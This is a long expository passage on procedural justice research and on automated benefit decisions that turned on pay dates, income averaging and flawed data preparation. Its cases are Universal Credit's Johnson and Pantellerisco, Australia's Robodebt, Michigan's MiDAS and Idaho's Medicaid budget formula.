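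Thibaut and Walker described imaginary disputes and several ways of settling them to American students, avoiding words such as "lawyer" and "judge" that would remind them of a real legal system. A strong majority thought the fairest procedure was one in which a neutral person decides after hearing an advocate for each side. MacCoun reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation, so familiarity with American trials is probably not the only reason for it. In Asian countries, people tended to divide between this procedure and mediation.

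In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler reviews the studies that followed. Some found that process control mattered more to people than decision control, and one found that only process control mattered, so people will let someone else decide if they can present their case beforehand.

People may prefer a procedure that is not the most accurate. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, decision-makers heard a more skewed selection of the available facts when each side had an advocate than when a neutral investigator gathered the evidence.

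Automation can unintentionally remove process control, which is a person's control over how their evidence is presented. If a benefit claimant used to bring her payslips to an interview, and software now takes her wages from tax records and adds them up by calendar month, she has lost that control to the agency, which already controlled the decision. She may not learn which income figure the software used until her claim is refused.

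### Leventhal's six criteria

In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, who was interested in how organisations share out pay and other resources, proposed a longer list of criteria. They can all be applied to the woman who lost her benefit over a one-month income figure. Suppose two of her four-weekly pay days fell in October.

- Consistency means that the agency treats similar people alike, and treats the same person alike from one occasion to the next. The software used the calendar month for everybody. But a friend with the same yearly wage, whose employer pays monthly, kept her benefit.
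- Bias suppression means keeping self-interest and favouritism out of the decision. No officer gained from her loss, though the agency would fail this criterion if it had picked the calendar month because that stops more claims.
- Accuracy means good information and a sound result. The October total is correct but is a poor guide to what she lives on.
- Correctability means that there is a way to put a wrong decision right. She can appeal, but the appeal is worth little if the officer only runs the same calculation again.
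- Representativeness means that the concerns of the people affected count at every stage. An officer read her objections, but nobody consulted people with four-weekly pay when the agency chose the period.
- Ethicality means that the process meets general moral standards. An honest and polite letter would help to satisfy it, and obtaining her payslips by deception would not.

Tyler points out that representation is the only item that Leventhal's list shares with Thibaut and Walker's theory. In *Organizational Justice*, a 2012 review of workplace research, Colquitt describes how later scholars merged the two into one account of procedural justice. They distinguished it from distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome, and later from the fairness of personal treatment and of explanations.

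Consistency over time can conflict with consistency across persons. Suppose two offices run the same software, but one counts a single month's income and the other averages three months. If neither office changes its setting, each claimant gets the same treatment year after year, but two people with identical payslips can get different answers because they live in different towns. If head office then imposes the three-month average everywhere, it creates consistency across persons but breaks consistency over time for every claimant of the first office. In a 1986 study by Tyler and Edith Barrett-Howard, people who judged procedures by consistency relied mainly on consistency across persons.

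### How much consistency counts in practice

Tyler studied which criteria people use to judge real encounters with authority. In the spring of 1984 he surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone. Of these, 652 had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year in enough depth to analyse. Nearly half had called the police for help, 31% had been stopped by them, and 23% had been to court. He asked these people how fair the procedures were and how fairly the officials had treated them, then used regression to estimate the weight of each criterion with the others held constant. A weight of 0.30 means that a rise of one standard deviation on that criterion goes with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in perceived fairness.

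| Criterion | What Tyler asked about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to be fair | How hard the police or judge had tried to be fair | 0.30 |
| Honesty | Whether officials had lied or done anything improper | 0.23 |
| Ethicality | Politeness and concern for the person's rights | 0.21 |
| Representation | The chance to present the case, and influence over the decision | 0.17 |
| Decision quality | Whether officials got the information they needed and tried to bring the problem into the open | 0.17 |
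| Correctability | Whether the person knew of a body that would hear a complaint | 0.14 |
| Lack of bias | Whether race, sex or another personal trait had affected the treatment or result, or officials had favoured one side | 0.07 |
| Consistency | How the treatment and result compared with past experience, expectations and other people's cases | 0.04 |

Together the criteria explained 69% of the variation in perceived fairness. The weight for consistency was not statistically significant. This surprised Tyler, because four earlier studies had found consistency to be the most important of Leventhal's criteria.

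His main explanation is that people usually lack the information to judge whether they were treated the same as others. A driver who gets a speeding ticket cannot easily compare her treatment with that of a neighbour who called the police about a noisy party. Only a third of respondents knew of a recent encounter that a friend, relative or neighbour had had with the police or courts. Yet 68% thought they had received the same treatment as others in similar situations, which must often have been a guess. Politeness, honesty and effort are easier to judge because one encounter is enough to form an impression of them.

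Tyler found some support for this explanation in interviews with prisoners, who know a good deal about typical sentences and compare their own with them. Employees can often see how a manager treats their colleagues, and Colquitt describes a 1986 study in which managers named consistent application of standards as one thing that makes a performance review fair.

There are other reasons not to read too much into the figure of 0.04. Tyler used the same comparisons with other people's cases to measure how favourable the person's experience had been, which he acknowledges is a conceptual problem. A respondent who did better than her neighbours was treated inconsistently, but she may have been pleased. Consistency also counted for slightly more among people with a bad result (0.09) than among those with a good one (−0.04), and claimants who have just lost a benefit are in the first group. Tyler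 surveyed people only once, after the event, so we cannot tell from the results whether judgments about honesty led people to see the process as fair, or seeing it as fair led to those judgments.

### Experiments on expectations and unequal treatment

Experimenters can overcome the lack of information by showing participants what to expect or how somebody else fared. Most experimenters vary "voice", the opportunity to give an opinion before the decision. People nearly always rate a procedure as fairer when they have voice.

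The Dutch psychologists Kees van den Bos, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke studied consistency over time in two experiments published in 1996. They led some participants to expect a chance to give their opinion and others to expect none, and then either gave them the chance or withheld it. Among participants who expected no say, those who got one judged the procedure less fair than those who didn't, reversing the usual effect of having a say. Claimants may therefore resent it when an agency corrects a poor method of preparing files, even if the new method is better for them, and a poor method that never changes may attract little criticism.

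*How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) includes two experiments on consistency across persons. In one, the experimenter gave another person a say but refused it to some participants. Participants reacted most negatively when both the experimenter and the favoured person belonged to a different social group from their own, which gave them grounds to suspect bias. In the other, the experimenter had expressed a preference for the other person, which made participants react more negatively only if they got no say themselves. People seem to look for a motive when a procedure treats them badly, and a decision-maker's bias provides one. A software setting has no attitude towards anyone, so a claimant harmed by it may find less to object to, although she loses just as much.

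People also differ in how much they mind inequality itself. In *Injustice for All or Just for Me?* (van Prooijen, Ståhl and colleagues, 2012), 138 Swedish students imagined competing with an equally qualified colleague, Robin, to take charge of an important new client. Management heard both of them, only one, or neither. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who were heard rated the procedure 4.56 on average, and those who were not rated it 2.28.

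The researchers had already sorted the students into "prosocials", who preferred equal and joint gains, and "proselfs", who preferred their own gain. When Robin had a hearing, both groups rated the procedure much higher if they had one too. When Robin had none, only the proselfs' ratings depended on whether they had one. Prosocials were more willing than proselfs to accept a procedure that gave neither them nor Robin a hearing. The students were reacting to an imagined job, but the result shows a weakness of consistency as a criterion, since an agency can satisfy it by refusing everybody a hearing.

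The same article notes that people rely mainly on their own treatment when they do not know how others fared, which fits Tyler's explanation. Most applicants for a benefit, a loan or a visa are in that position.

### The fair process effect and its limits

The fair process effect is the tendency of people to accept a decision more readily, even an unfavourable one, when they think the process was fair. MacCoun illustrates it with a New Jersey programme from the 1980s. To relieve its courts, the state required arbitration for car accident claims worth up to $15,000. Arbitration was a short, informal hearing with a non-binding result. Officials expected to save time, but cases took longer to finish because people who would have settled privately chose a hearing instead. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both sides rated the wish to "tell my side of the story"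 above winning or saving money.

People also act on how fair they think a process is. A study of arbitration in federal courts across nine states found that the perceived fairness of the procedure was a stronger predictor of whether people accepted the award than the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20).

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, drew on 45 independent samples from courts, workplaces and laboratories and found that fair procedure influences people's reactions more when the result is bad than when it is good. In one study, the experimenter gave participants fair or unfair pay for clerical work and measured that work by a valid or invalid method. Participants stole most when the pay was unfair and the method invalid. Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulated studies that had found this pattern, so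 their review shows how widely it occurs but is less reliable on how often it is absent.

A few studies found the opposite pattern, mostly when researchers measured how people felt about themselves. A person who gets a bad result from a careful process has less reason to blame the process and may blame herself. For example, a claimant whose benefit stopped because of an odd pay date might conclude after a thorough and courteous review that she was wrong to apply.

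In experiments published in 1997, van den Bos and colleagues found that participants who knew what another person had received judged their own result by comparing the two, while those who did not know relied on whether the procedure seemed fair. A claimant who cannot see other cases may therefore take a polite letter and an attentive officer as evidence that the amount is right.

Giving people a say can improve their view of an authority even when what they say affects nothing. MacCoun thinks this leaves people open to manipulation. He also discusses the worry that satisfaction with procedure may partly be "false consciousness", in which people come to accept arrangements that work against them. The research does not settle how often this happens, because satisfaction surveys cannot show whether a hearing affected the decision.

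### How people judge algorithms

Most of this research concerns human decision-makers. When software decides, people's judgments of fairness depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, participants read about management decisions described as made by either an algorithm or a person. They judged the two equally fair for tasks such as scheduling shifts. For hiring and evaluating staff, which they saw as needing human skills, they judged the algorithm less fair and trusted it less.

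Explanations have a less predictable effect. In a 2018 study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Reuben Binns and colleagues gave people different kinds of explanation for automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance. The kind of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several kinds and could compare them. People who saw only one kind responded more to the situation described than to the kind of explanation.

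Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, studied how people react to predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. They surveyed 358 American adults, each of whom considered one of eight uses of AI, ranging from finding tumours and choosing people for a tax audit to removing fake reviews and giving out airline upgrades. Participants rated the fairness of a system that matched human experts' decisions most of the time. They then rated it again after learning that a second system matched the experts equally often but gave different results from the first in some cases.

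Their average rating did not change significantly. Agreement with the two questions about whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points on a scale from −3 to 3, while agreement with the other two, about whether it was appropriate to use the system at all, rose by 0.13. The difference between the two shifts was statistically significant but small, and the researchers found it in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

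The design may have hidden a larger reaction. Participants had read a lesson saying that multiplicity was common before they gave their first rating, so the second rating measured only what the specific example added. None of them learned that the disagreement affected a decision about themselves. Meyer and colleagues expect that people who learned this would rate the system as less fair.

Participants had much clearer views on what to do when the two systems disagree. Each made eight choices between pairs of remedies drawn from these six:

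- let a human expert decide;
- train a more complex model and use its answer;
- give the person the favourable result;
- give the person the unfavourable result;
- keep the original model's answer;
- choose at random.

Participants picked the human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons in which that option appeared, significantly more often than any other. They picked random choice in 27.9%, less often than every option except the automatic unfavourable result. They chose the more complex model more often than chance would predict, and keeping the original model less often. They chose the human expert even more often when the stakes were high. They were more willing to accept random choice, or to give everyone in dispute the good result, for rewards such as access to a health care plan than for punishments.

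Before seeing the list, participants wrote their own ideas. In every scenario, most suggested a human, and more than 80% did so for tumours, job probation and access to a health care plan. Some suggested random choice, often for airline upgrades and occasionally for tax audits.

The dislike of random choice is a problem for philosophers who defend lotteries as a fair way to handle cases that equally good models decide differently. Meyer and colleagues point out that for someone who meets the system once, a random pick is mathematically no different from using whichever model the developers happened to choose. In both cases, her outcome depends on something unrelated to her merits. Yet participants usually preferred the original model to the random pick. The researchers suggest that a fixed model may seem more accountable and predictable, or that people expect machine learning to find a right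 answer and so find a lottery too crude. The survey did not establish which of these reasons, if any, participants had.

The preference for a human needs similar care. A second expert might disagree with the first, just as a second model can, and the person would still see only one answer. The officers' workload also depends on how many cases are in dispute. If two models disagree about 3 applicants in 100, officers can review all three. If they disagree about 40, officers will do much of the work the software was meant to save. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce disagreement and sending only the remaining disputed cases to people.

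All eight scenarios involved two models, whereas an agency that prepares files inconsistently may have only one. The claimant's position is much the same in both cases, because an equally good alternative would have given her a different answer. But people may judge the cases differently, because a choice between averaging income over one month or three is easier to understand than a choice between models, and a claimant may well have an opinion about which period is more sensible.

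### When a process feels fair but its inputs are unstable

Perceived fairness depends on what people can see, and claimants rarely see how an agency prepared their file. Priest could detect unstable decisions on complaints against financial firms because he submitted each complaint in many versions. A real customer submits one version and receives one decision. If the firm replied promptly and politely, told her where to appeal and seemed to have considered what she wrote, it would do well on most of the criteria that mattered in Chicago. She would have no reason to suspect that different wording might have brought her compensation.

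An organization could also raise its fairness score without making its decisions more stable. Suppose an agency finds that 15% of its decisions would change if the files were prepared in another sensible way. It rewrites its letters and adds a box where claimants can comment on the decision. Given the evidence about voice and respect, claimants would probably think the process fairer. But if nobody used the comments to check the files, 15% of decisions would still change if the files were prepared differently.

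People can also have good grounds to resent a procedure whose inputs are stable. An agency might prepare every file by a carefully justified method, test it against the alternatives and find that almost no decisions change, but then send curt refusals with no invitation to reply. Respect and a chance to answer are part of fair treatment, so the resentment would be justified, but it would not be evidence that the inputs were unstable.

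Claimants can see some input faults, such as a false travel record in the Child Benefit checks. But a claimant whose income the software averaged over the wrong number of months sees a correct figure on her letter. Complaints and satisfaction surveys will therefore pick up false records much more readily than arbitrary choices of method. An agency that receives few complaints still has to prepare the same files in different ways to find out how many decisions change.

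## Time periods and averages: benefit decisions that turned on dates

Benefit agencies usually compare a person's income with a limit over a fixed period, such as a month or a fortnight. Many schemes ignore earnings up to an allowance and pay nothing once earnings pass a ceiling, so a pound earned in one period can reduce the benefit more than a pound earned in another. Two people with the same yearly wage can therefore receive different amounts if the agency divides their wages between periods differently. In the British, Australian and American schemes described here, the agencies mostly had correct wage totals, but the dates they attached to them caused problems.

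### Two paydays in one period

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates it for each monthly "assessment period", which starts on the same day of the month as the original claim. Employers report each wage payment to HMRC, which passes the reports to the DWP. A computer then works out the award by taking the household's maximum amount and deducting a share of earnings, 63% at the time of the dispute. Claimants who have children or a limited capability for work can earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before the deduction applies.

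The leading case on this calculation is the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), brought by four working single mothers. One of them, Danielle Johnson, was a school dinner lady whose employer spread her term-time pay over the year and paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Jobcentre staff had told her to complete the form immediately, and she said nobody warned her that the date could affect her money.

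When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, the claimant's pay arrived early and could fall into the previous assessment period. According to the 2019 High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, she received her November pay on 30 November 2017 and her December pay on 29 December. Both dates fell in the same assessment period, and the next one contained no wage.

The table applies the rules of the time to a steady wage of £472. Her actual awards also varied for other reasons.

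| Two consecutive periods | Wages counted | Wages above the £192 allowance | Deduction at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary periods | £472 + £472 | £280 + £280 | £352.80 |
| One double and one empty period | £944 + £0 | £752 + £0 | £473.76 |

She lost £120.96 each time this happened, because an empty period has no wage for the allowance to protect. Her wage does not affect the size of the loss. If $w$ is the monthly wage and $a$ the allowance, the extra deduction is

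$$0.63(2w - a) - 2 \times 0.63(w - a) = 0.63a.$$

This holds as long as she earns more than the allowance and the double wage does not reduce her award to zero. By the time of the appeal, the allowance for claimants in her position was £292, which raised the loss to £183.96.

The judgment sets out the 2018 calendar for a claimant with these dates. Four assessment periods contained no wage and three contained two wages. The period with two wages that corresponded to January's empty one had ended in December 2017. Losing the allowance four times cost £483.84, close to the £500 a year that Ms Johnson told the court she was losing.

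The awards also varied widely from month to month. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in others, and went to food banks. She refused a promotion because two payments of the higher wage in one assessment period would have ended her award for that month. Her sister, whose assessment period started on the 15th, did not have this problem. Ms Woods closed her claim and applied again, hoping to get new dates, but she got the old ones back because fewer than six months had passed. Two of the other women asked their employers for a different payday, and both employers refused.

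The outcome could also depend on which date payroll staff entered. HMRC's guidance told employers who paid early because of a bank holiday to report the contractual payday, not the actual one. The claimants said that following this guidance would have solved the problem for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last *working* day.

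### The government's defences

The High Court had ruled against the DWP on the meaning of regulation 54, which bases a claimant's earned income for a period on "the actual amounts received" in it. The judges thought the words "based on" left room to count a wage in the month it was for. The Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that the regulation also covers people who earn a bonus for six months' sales and tradesmen who take a lump sum at the end of a long job. If someone had to work out which period each payment related to, a computer could no longer calculate the awards. On the government's reading, the DWP's software had applied the regulation correctly to accurate wage reports.

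The claimants won on a different ground, irrationality. They argued that no reasonable minister would have failed to add an exception for people in their position. The government's barrister accepted that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and had no policy reason behind it, but argued that the disadvantages of a solution outweighed the benefits.

The government argued that an assessment period was never meant to match a calendar month, and that the claimants' problems arose because their employers paid them irregularly. Rose answered that the DWP had chosen a monthly cycle because about 75% of workers are paid monthly. By the government's logic, all of those workers are paid irregularly, since any payday can fall on a weekend.

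He also argued that a scheme for millions of people needs bright lines, or simple rules without exceptions, and that some people will always fall just on the wrong side. Rose agreed that this can justify a rule such as a minimum age of 18. But the regulations already contained exceptions. One ignores compensation paid to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing, and another creates a special short assessment period to spare officials trouble after some successful appeals. She thought it irrational to refuse a narrow exception for monthly-paid workers merely because officials could not devise one for people with truly irregular income.

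The argument from automation was stronger. The Universal Credit computer system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018, and the DWP expected to spend another £1 billion to finish it. One official said that a change would mean rebuilding the calculator, which would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds or more, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million. Staff could correct each claimant's case by hand in about an hour and a half. Correcting the cases of 85,000 people, the highest estimate of the number affected before the court, would take about 127,500 hours, and staff would have to repeat some of the work whenever a claimant changed jobs.

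Rose accepted that automation saves money and lets awards respond quickly to changes, but not that programmers were unable to make the software recognise two roughly equal payments near the end of a period and move one of them. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and the DWP had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Papers from 2012 also showed that officials had told the minister the system could flag large, unexpected changes in earnings.

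She then considered the harm to the tens of thousands of people who were likely to face the same problem for as long as they claimed. It gave them reasons to avoid work, although the scheme was meant to encourage it. She said the threshold for irrationality was "very high, but it is not insuperable", and found that this was one of the rare cases that met it. Lord Justice Underhill agreed, but stressed that the decision depended on its own facts. He wrote that a court should not call a complex system irrational just because it produces hard cases, and that the ruling did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit generally.

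None of the judges found that the DWP had denied anyone a hearing or acted with bias. An officer who gave Ms Johnson a hearing would still have had to apply the regulation as it stood.

### Why a worker paid every four weeks lost

The woman in the running example, with two four-weekly paydays in October, would get little help from *Johnson*. Her circumstances are closer to those of Sharon Pantellerisco, who was also paid every four weeks. Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week caring for her grandmother, who has dementia, and earned the national living wage, which was then £8.21 an hour.

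Her dispute concerned the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits, which was £1,666.67 a month in her case. The cap does not apply in a period when the claimant's earnings reach what someone would make from 16 hours a week at the national living wage. The regulations convert that weekly figure into a monthly one by multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12:

$$\pounds 8.21 \times 16 \times 52 \div 12 = \pounds 569.23.$$

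Ms Pantellerisco worked exactly those hours at that rate, but her pay for four weeks was £525.44, according to *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that represented her and three of the *Johnson* claimants. She fell £43.79 short in eleven periods out of twelve and passed in the one that contained two paydays. A colleague with the same hours and hourly rate, but monthly pay, would have passed every time.

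Each capped month cost her about £490, or about £5,390 over eleven months. That was about eleven times Ms Johnson's yearly loss. The High Court ruled in her favour in 2020, finding that the reasoning in *Johnson* applied even more strongly to a problem that arose in eleven months of the year rather than a few.

The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021). Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, gave the judgment and called the similarity between the cases superficial. Ms Johnson was paid monthly, as the scheme was designed for, but a bank holiday sometimes pushed one wage into the wrong month, and moving it back was fine-tuning. Ms Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the assessment period at all, which he described as "a real and fundamental mismatch".

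The remedy would also have been different. In *Johnson* the DWP only had to change the date it assigned to a wage the claimant had already received. To help Ms Pantellerisco, it would have had to count a couple of extra days' wages as received each month before her employer paid them. A civil servant gave evidence that this meant predicting earnings, and that any reform would have to cope with fluctuating pay and with people with several jobs on different pay cycles. The High Court judge had thought the difficulty largely solved, because employers already tell HMRC how often they pay each worker. Underhill replied that knowing the pay cycle does not settle how to count wages that have not yet been paid.

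Underhill thought the court had to be especially slow to intervene because ministers had deliberately based the cap on receipts in a calendar month and both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations. Her barrister proposed a return to counting hours worked, which would have undone a central decision of the reform. Underhill also noted that the problem affected only people with exactly these hours, this rate and a non-monthly pay cycle, some of whom could escape it by working an hour or two more. He accepted that their numbers were substantial, that the result looked anomalous and that many could not escape it. He hoped the DWP would find a solution, but did not think its failure to find one so far was irrational.

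The judgment is sensible about how far judges should go in redesigning a benefit, but less convincing about whether the problem was hard to solve. In *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*, an article for CPAG's bulletin, Hall points out that the threshold could be lowered to the least that a person working 16 hours a week can receive in any period, an option the court did not consider. An assessment period always lasts at least 28 days, so it normally contains at least one four-weekly payday, two fortnightly ones or four weekly ones. The pay in each case comes to £525.44. With the threshold at that level, the DWP would not have had to predict anybody's pay. The drawback is that monthly-paid workers could have escaped the cap with slightly under 15 hours a week.

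The *Johnson* claimants could point to a date that was plainly better than the one in use, and that HMRC told employers to report. Ms Pantellerisco could show that her treatment was odd, but she had not settled on a replacement that the court could call clearly right, and her greater loss did not make up for that. The Supreme Court refused her permission to appeal in August 2022. A separate claim that the cap discriminates against people with four-weekly pay remains undecided.

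### What changed for claimants

After *Johnson*, the government amended the regulations with effect from 16 November 2020. If an employer pays someone "on a regular monthly basis" and reports two payments in one assessment period, the DWP may now count one of them in a different period. Osborne's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* gives an example from the official guidance. A man whose assessment period starts on the 28th normally gets his pay that day, but receives his December wage on the 24th because of the Christmas holidays. Officials treat that wage as paid in the period that starts on 28 December.

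At first, claimants had to spot the problem in their award notice and report it before the payment went out. A minister told Parliament that officials moved wages for 2,689 claimants in the eight weeks to 23 May 2021, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister warned that the data were of uncertain quality, and the figure cannot show how many people had failed to notice or report an error.

The DWP automated the search for double payments in August 2021, a little over a year after the court had rejected its evidence that this was impracticable. The official in charge of Universal Credit, who had testified in the case, conceded that a solution was possible without breaking the system's core design. Hall reported in October 2022 that the automatic search still missed some people, a few of them repeatedly. She suspected that it worked less well when a wage needed to move forward to the next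 period than when it needed to move back. Staff also still seemed to be making the adjustments by hand after the software had found the cases.

People who had lost money before the amendment had to argue that they were owed it. The claimant in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital records assistant, received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020 because each contained two monthly wages. A lower tribunal rejected her appeal on the ground that the new regulations did not apply to the past. The Upper Tribunal held that the old method had already been unlawful for people in her position, at least from the decisions challenged in *Johnson*. It told the DWP to decide her entitlement again without using the old method for the periods before the change, even though the text of the regulations then prescribed it.

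The correction still covers only monthly pay. In UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026), a written record of an answer given in November 2026, a minister confirmed that the 2020 regulations remain the government's response and that the process is automated in most cases. An MP had asked whether ministers planned to review the rules, and the minister did not announce a review. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Universal credit and employee pay* still warns that one assessment period will sometimes include two wages for workers paid every four weeks, or three for those paid fortnightly. According to CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, the Upper Tribunal has held that this treatment of four-weekly pay is lawful. Citizens Advice's *A better fit* argues that monthly assessment does not match how people are paid, and proposes options for the government's review of the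 benefit.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Basing Universal Credit on average earnings would have helped Ms Johnson. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 allowed ministers to calculate the benefit this way, but they chose not to. In Australia, an agency averaged people's income without legal authority and claimed more than a billion dollars from people who did not owe it.

Centrelink, the Australian agency that pays benefits, worked out entitlement for each fortnight from the income that people reported. The tax office held the total that each employer had paid a person over the tax year. Officials had long compared the two records to find under-reporting, and normally asked employers for payslips when the records differed. Under the scheme that critics named Robodebt, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, the agency instead asked the person to explain the difference. If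 the person gave no satisfactory answer, the software could divide the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the employment period on the tax record, often a whole year, and calculate a debt from the result. The person then had to disprove the figure, often with payslips several years old.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year. She then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over all 26.

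| | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (claiming) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging keeps the total right but moves half of it into the fortnights when she was on benefit, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under the 2016–17 income test for Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, the first A$104 a fortnight did not count. Each dollar from there to A$254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight cut the payment by A$522.60, which was nearly the whole payment for a single person. She would get a demand for about A$6,800 for the 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing.

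If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. Averaging was therefore most reliable for people with steady jobs and least reliable for casual workers, students and people who moved in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people by this method and collected about A$751 million. Tribunal members began to reject such debts in 2017. One of them, the law professor Terry Carney, held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on them.

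Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards an alleged debt of about A$2,750, challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019, days after ministers had stopped the use of averaging as the only evidence of a debt. With both sides' consent, the court declared that the demand was not valid because the information before the decision-maker could not support the conclusion that she owed the money. Because of the concession, the court did not hear full argument or give a detailed judgment on averaging, but the reason it gave applied to everyone whose debt rested on an average alone.

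This legal fault differs from the one in *Johnson*, where the British computer followed the regulation and the court found the lack of an exception irrational. Australian law required a figure for each fortnight, which a yearly average did not provide, so the debts had no lawful basis. In the terms used for input preparation, averaging was never among the defensible alternatives for these cases.

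A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the need to change the law or clearly explain averaging. She found that Scott Morrison, then the minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also found that departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, and Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths.

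The government had agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would bring total compensation to A$587 million.

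### Income spreading in Michigan

The US state of Michigan made a similar error with unemployment insurance. From October 2013 to August 2015, its agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and decide fraud cases, often with no human involvement. Employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim unemployment benefit by the week. Where the records appeared to conflict, the software could spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks, a method called income spreading.

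For example, a man might earn US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lose his job, and claim benefits for the other nine weeks, truthfully reporting no wages. Spreading his earnings evenly over the quarter gives him US$400 every week, so he seems to have concealed US$3,600. An Australian in this position received a demand for repayment. Michigan could also treat the false weekly figures as evidence that the claimant had lied, and the penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment.

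The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found 93% were wrong. This error rate reflects every fault in the process, including questionnaires that never reached people, not just income spreading. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue due process claims against officials who had worked on the system. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could also seek damages from the state under its own constitution, and the state settled that case for US$20 million.

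## Missing records, categories and retraining: how data preparation changes a model's decisions

Even if an agency gets a claimant's own wages and dates right, it can still treat her badly because of how the developers of its formula handled other people's records years earlier. One example is the Medicaid budget formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Idaho due process case.

### Idaho's Medicaid budgets

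The people who sued were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for institutional care but chose to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for their support. Software at the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare set a yearly budget for each of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme.

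In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Chief Judge Lynn Winmill described how the software worked. An assessor visited the person, ticked boxes on a six-page form and copied the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further adjustments.

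The department built the formula from only a small share of past participants' records, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016).

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After staff threw out plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
| After they removed 643 whose Medicaid numbers matched nothing in the department's systems | about 1,570 |
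| After they removed incomplete or unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million | 998 |
| After the statistical software skipped records with no assessment data | 733 |

The court put the loss at 66%, which fits the drop from about 2,200 records to 733. The department left out 79% of the original 3,512. When it built the formula, it did not find out why the software had skipped the last 265.

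The department argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill replied that known errors on this scale pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. Even a large enough sample can be unrepresentative, and this one substantially underrepresented the region around Caldwell. The department's own analyst blamed a change in how the region kept its database.

Winmill also found that the department's staff estimated the formula set too low a budget for 10% to 15% of participants. They knew the formula needed recalculating every year, but nobody had done this or checked how many people were getting too little. Before the department abolished human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because people with obviously low budgets had the most reason to seek a review.

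The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", and therefore violated due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so Winmill ordered the department to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the formula and test it regularly. He ordered three more plans to make appeals workable:

- written standards for the "health and safety" test that decided many appeals;
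- a suitable representative for every participant before the department confirmed a cut;
- access to the assessment booklet, which the department had kept out of hearings because its publisher objected to copying.

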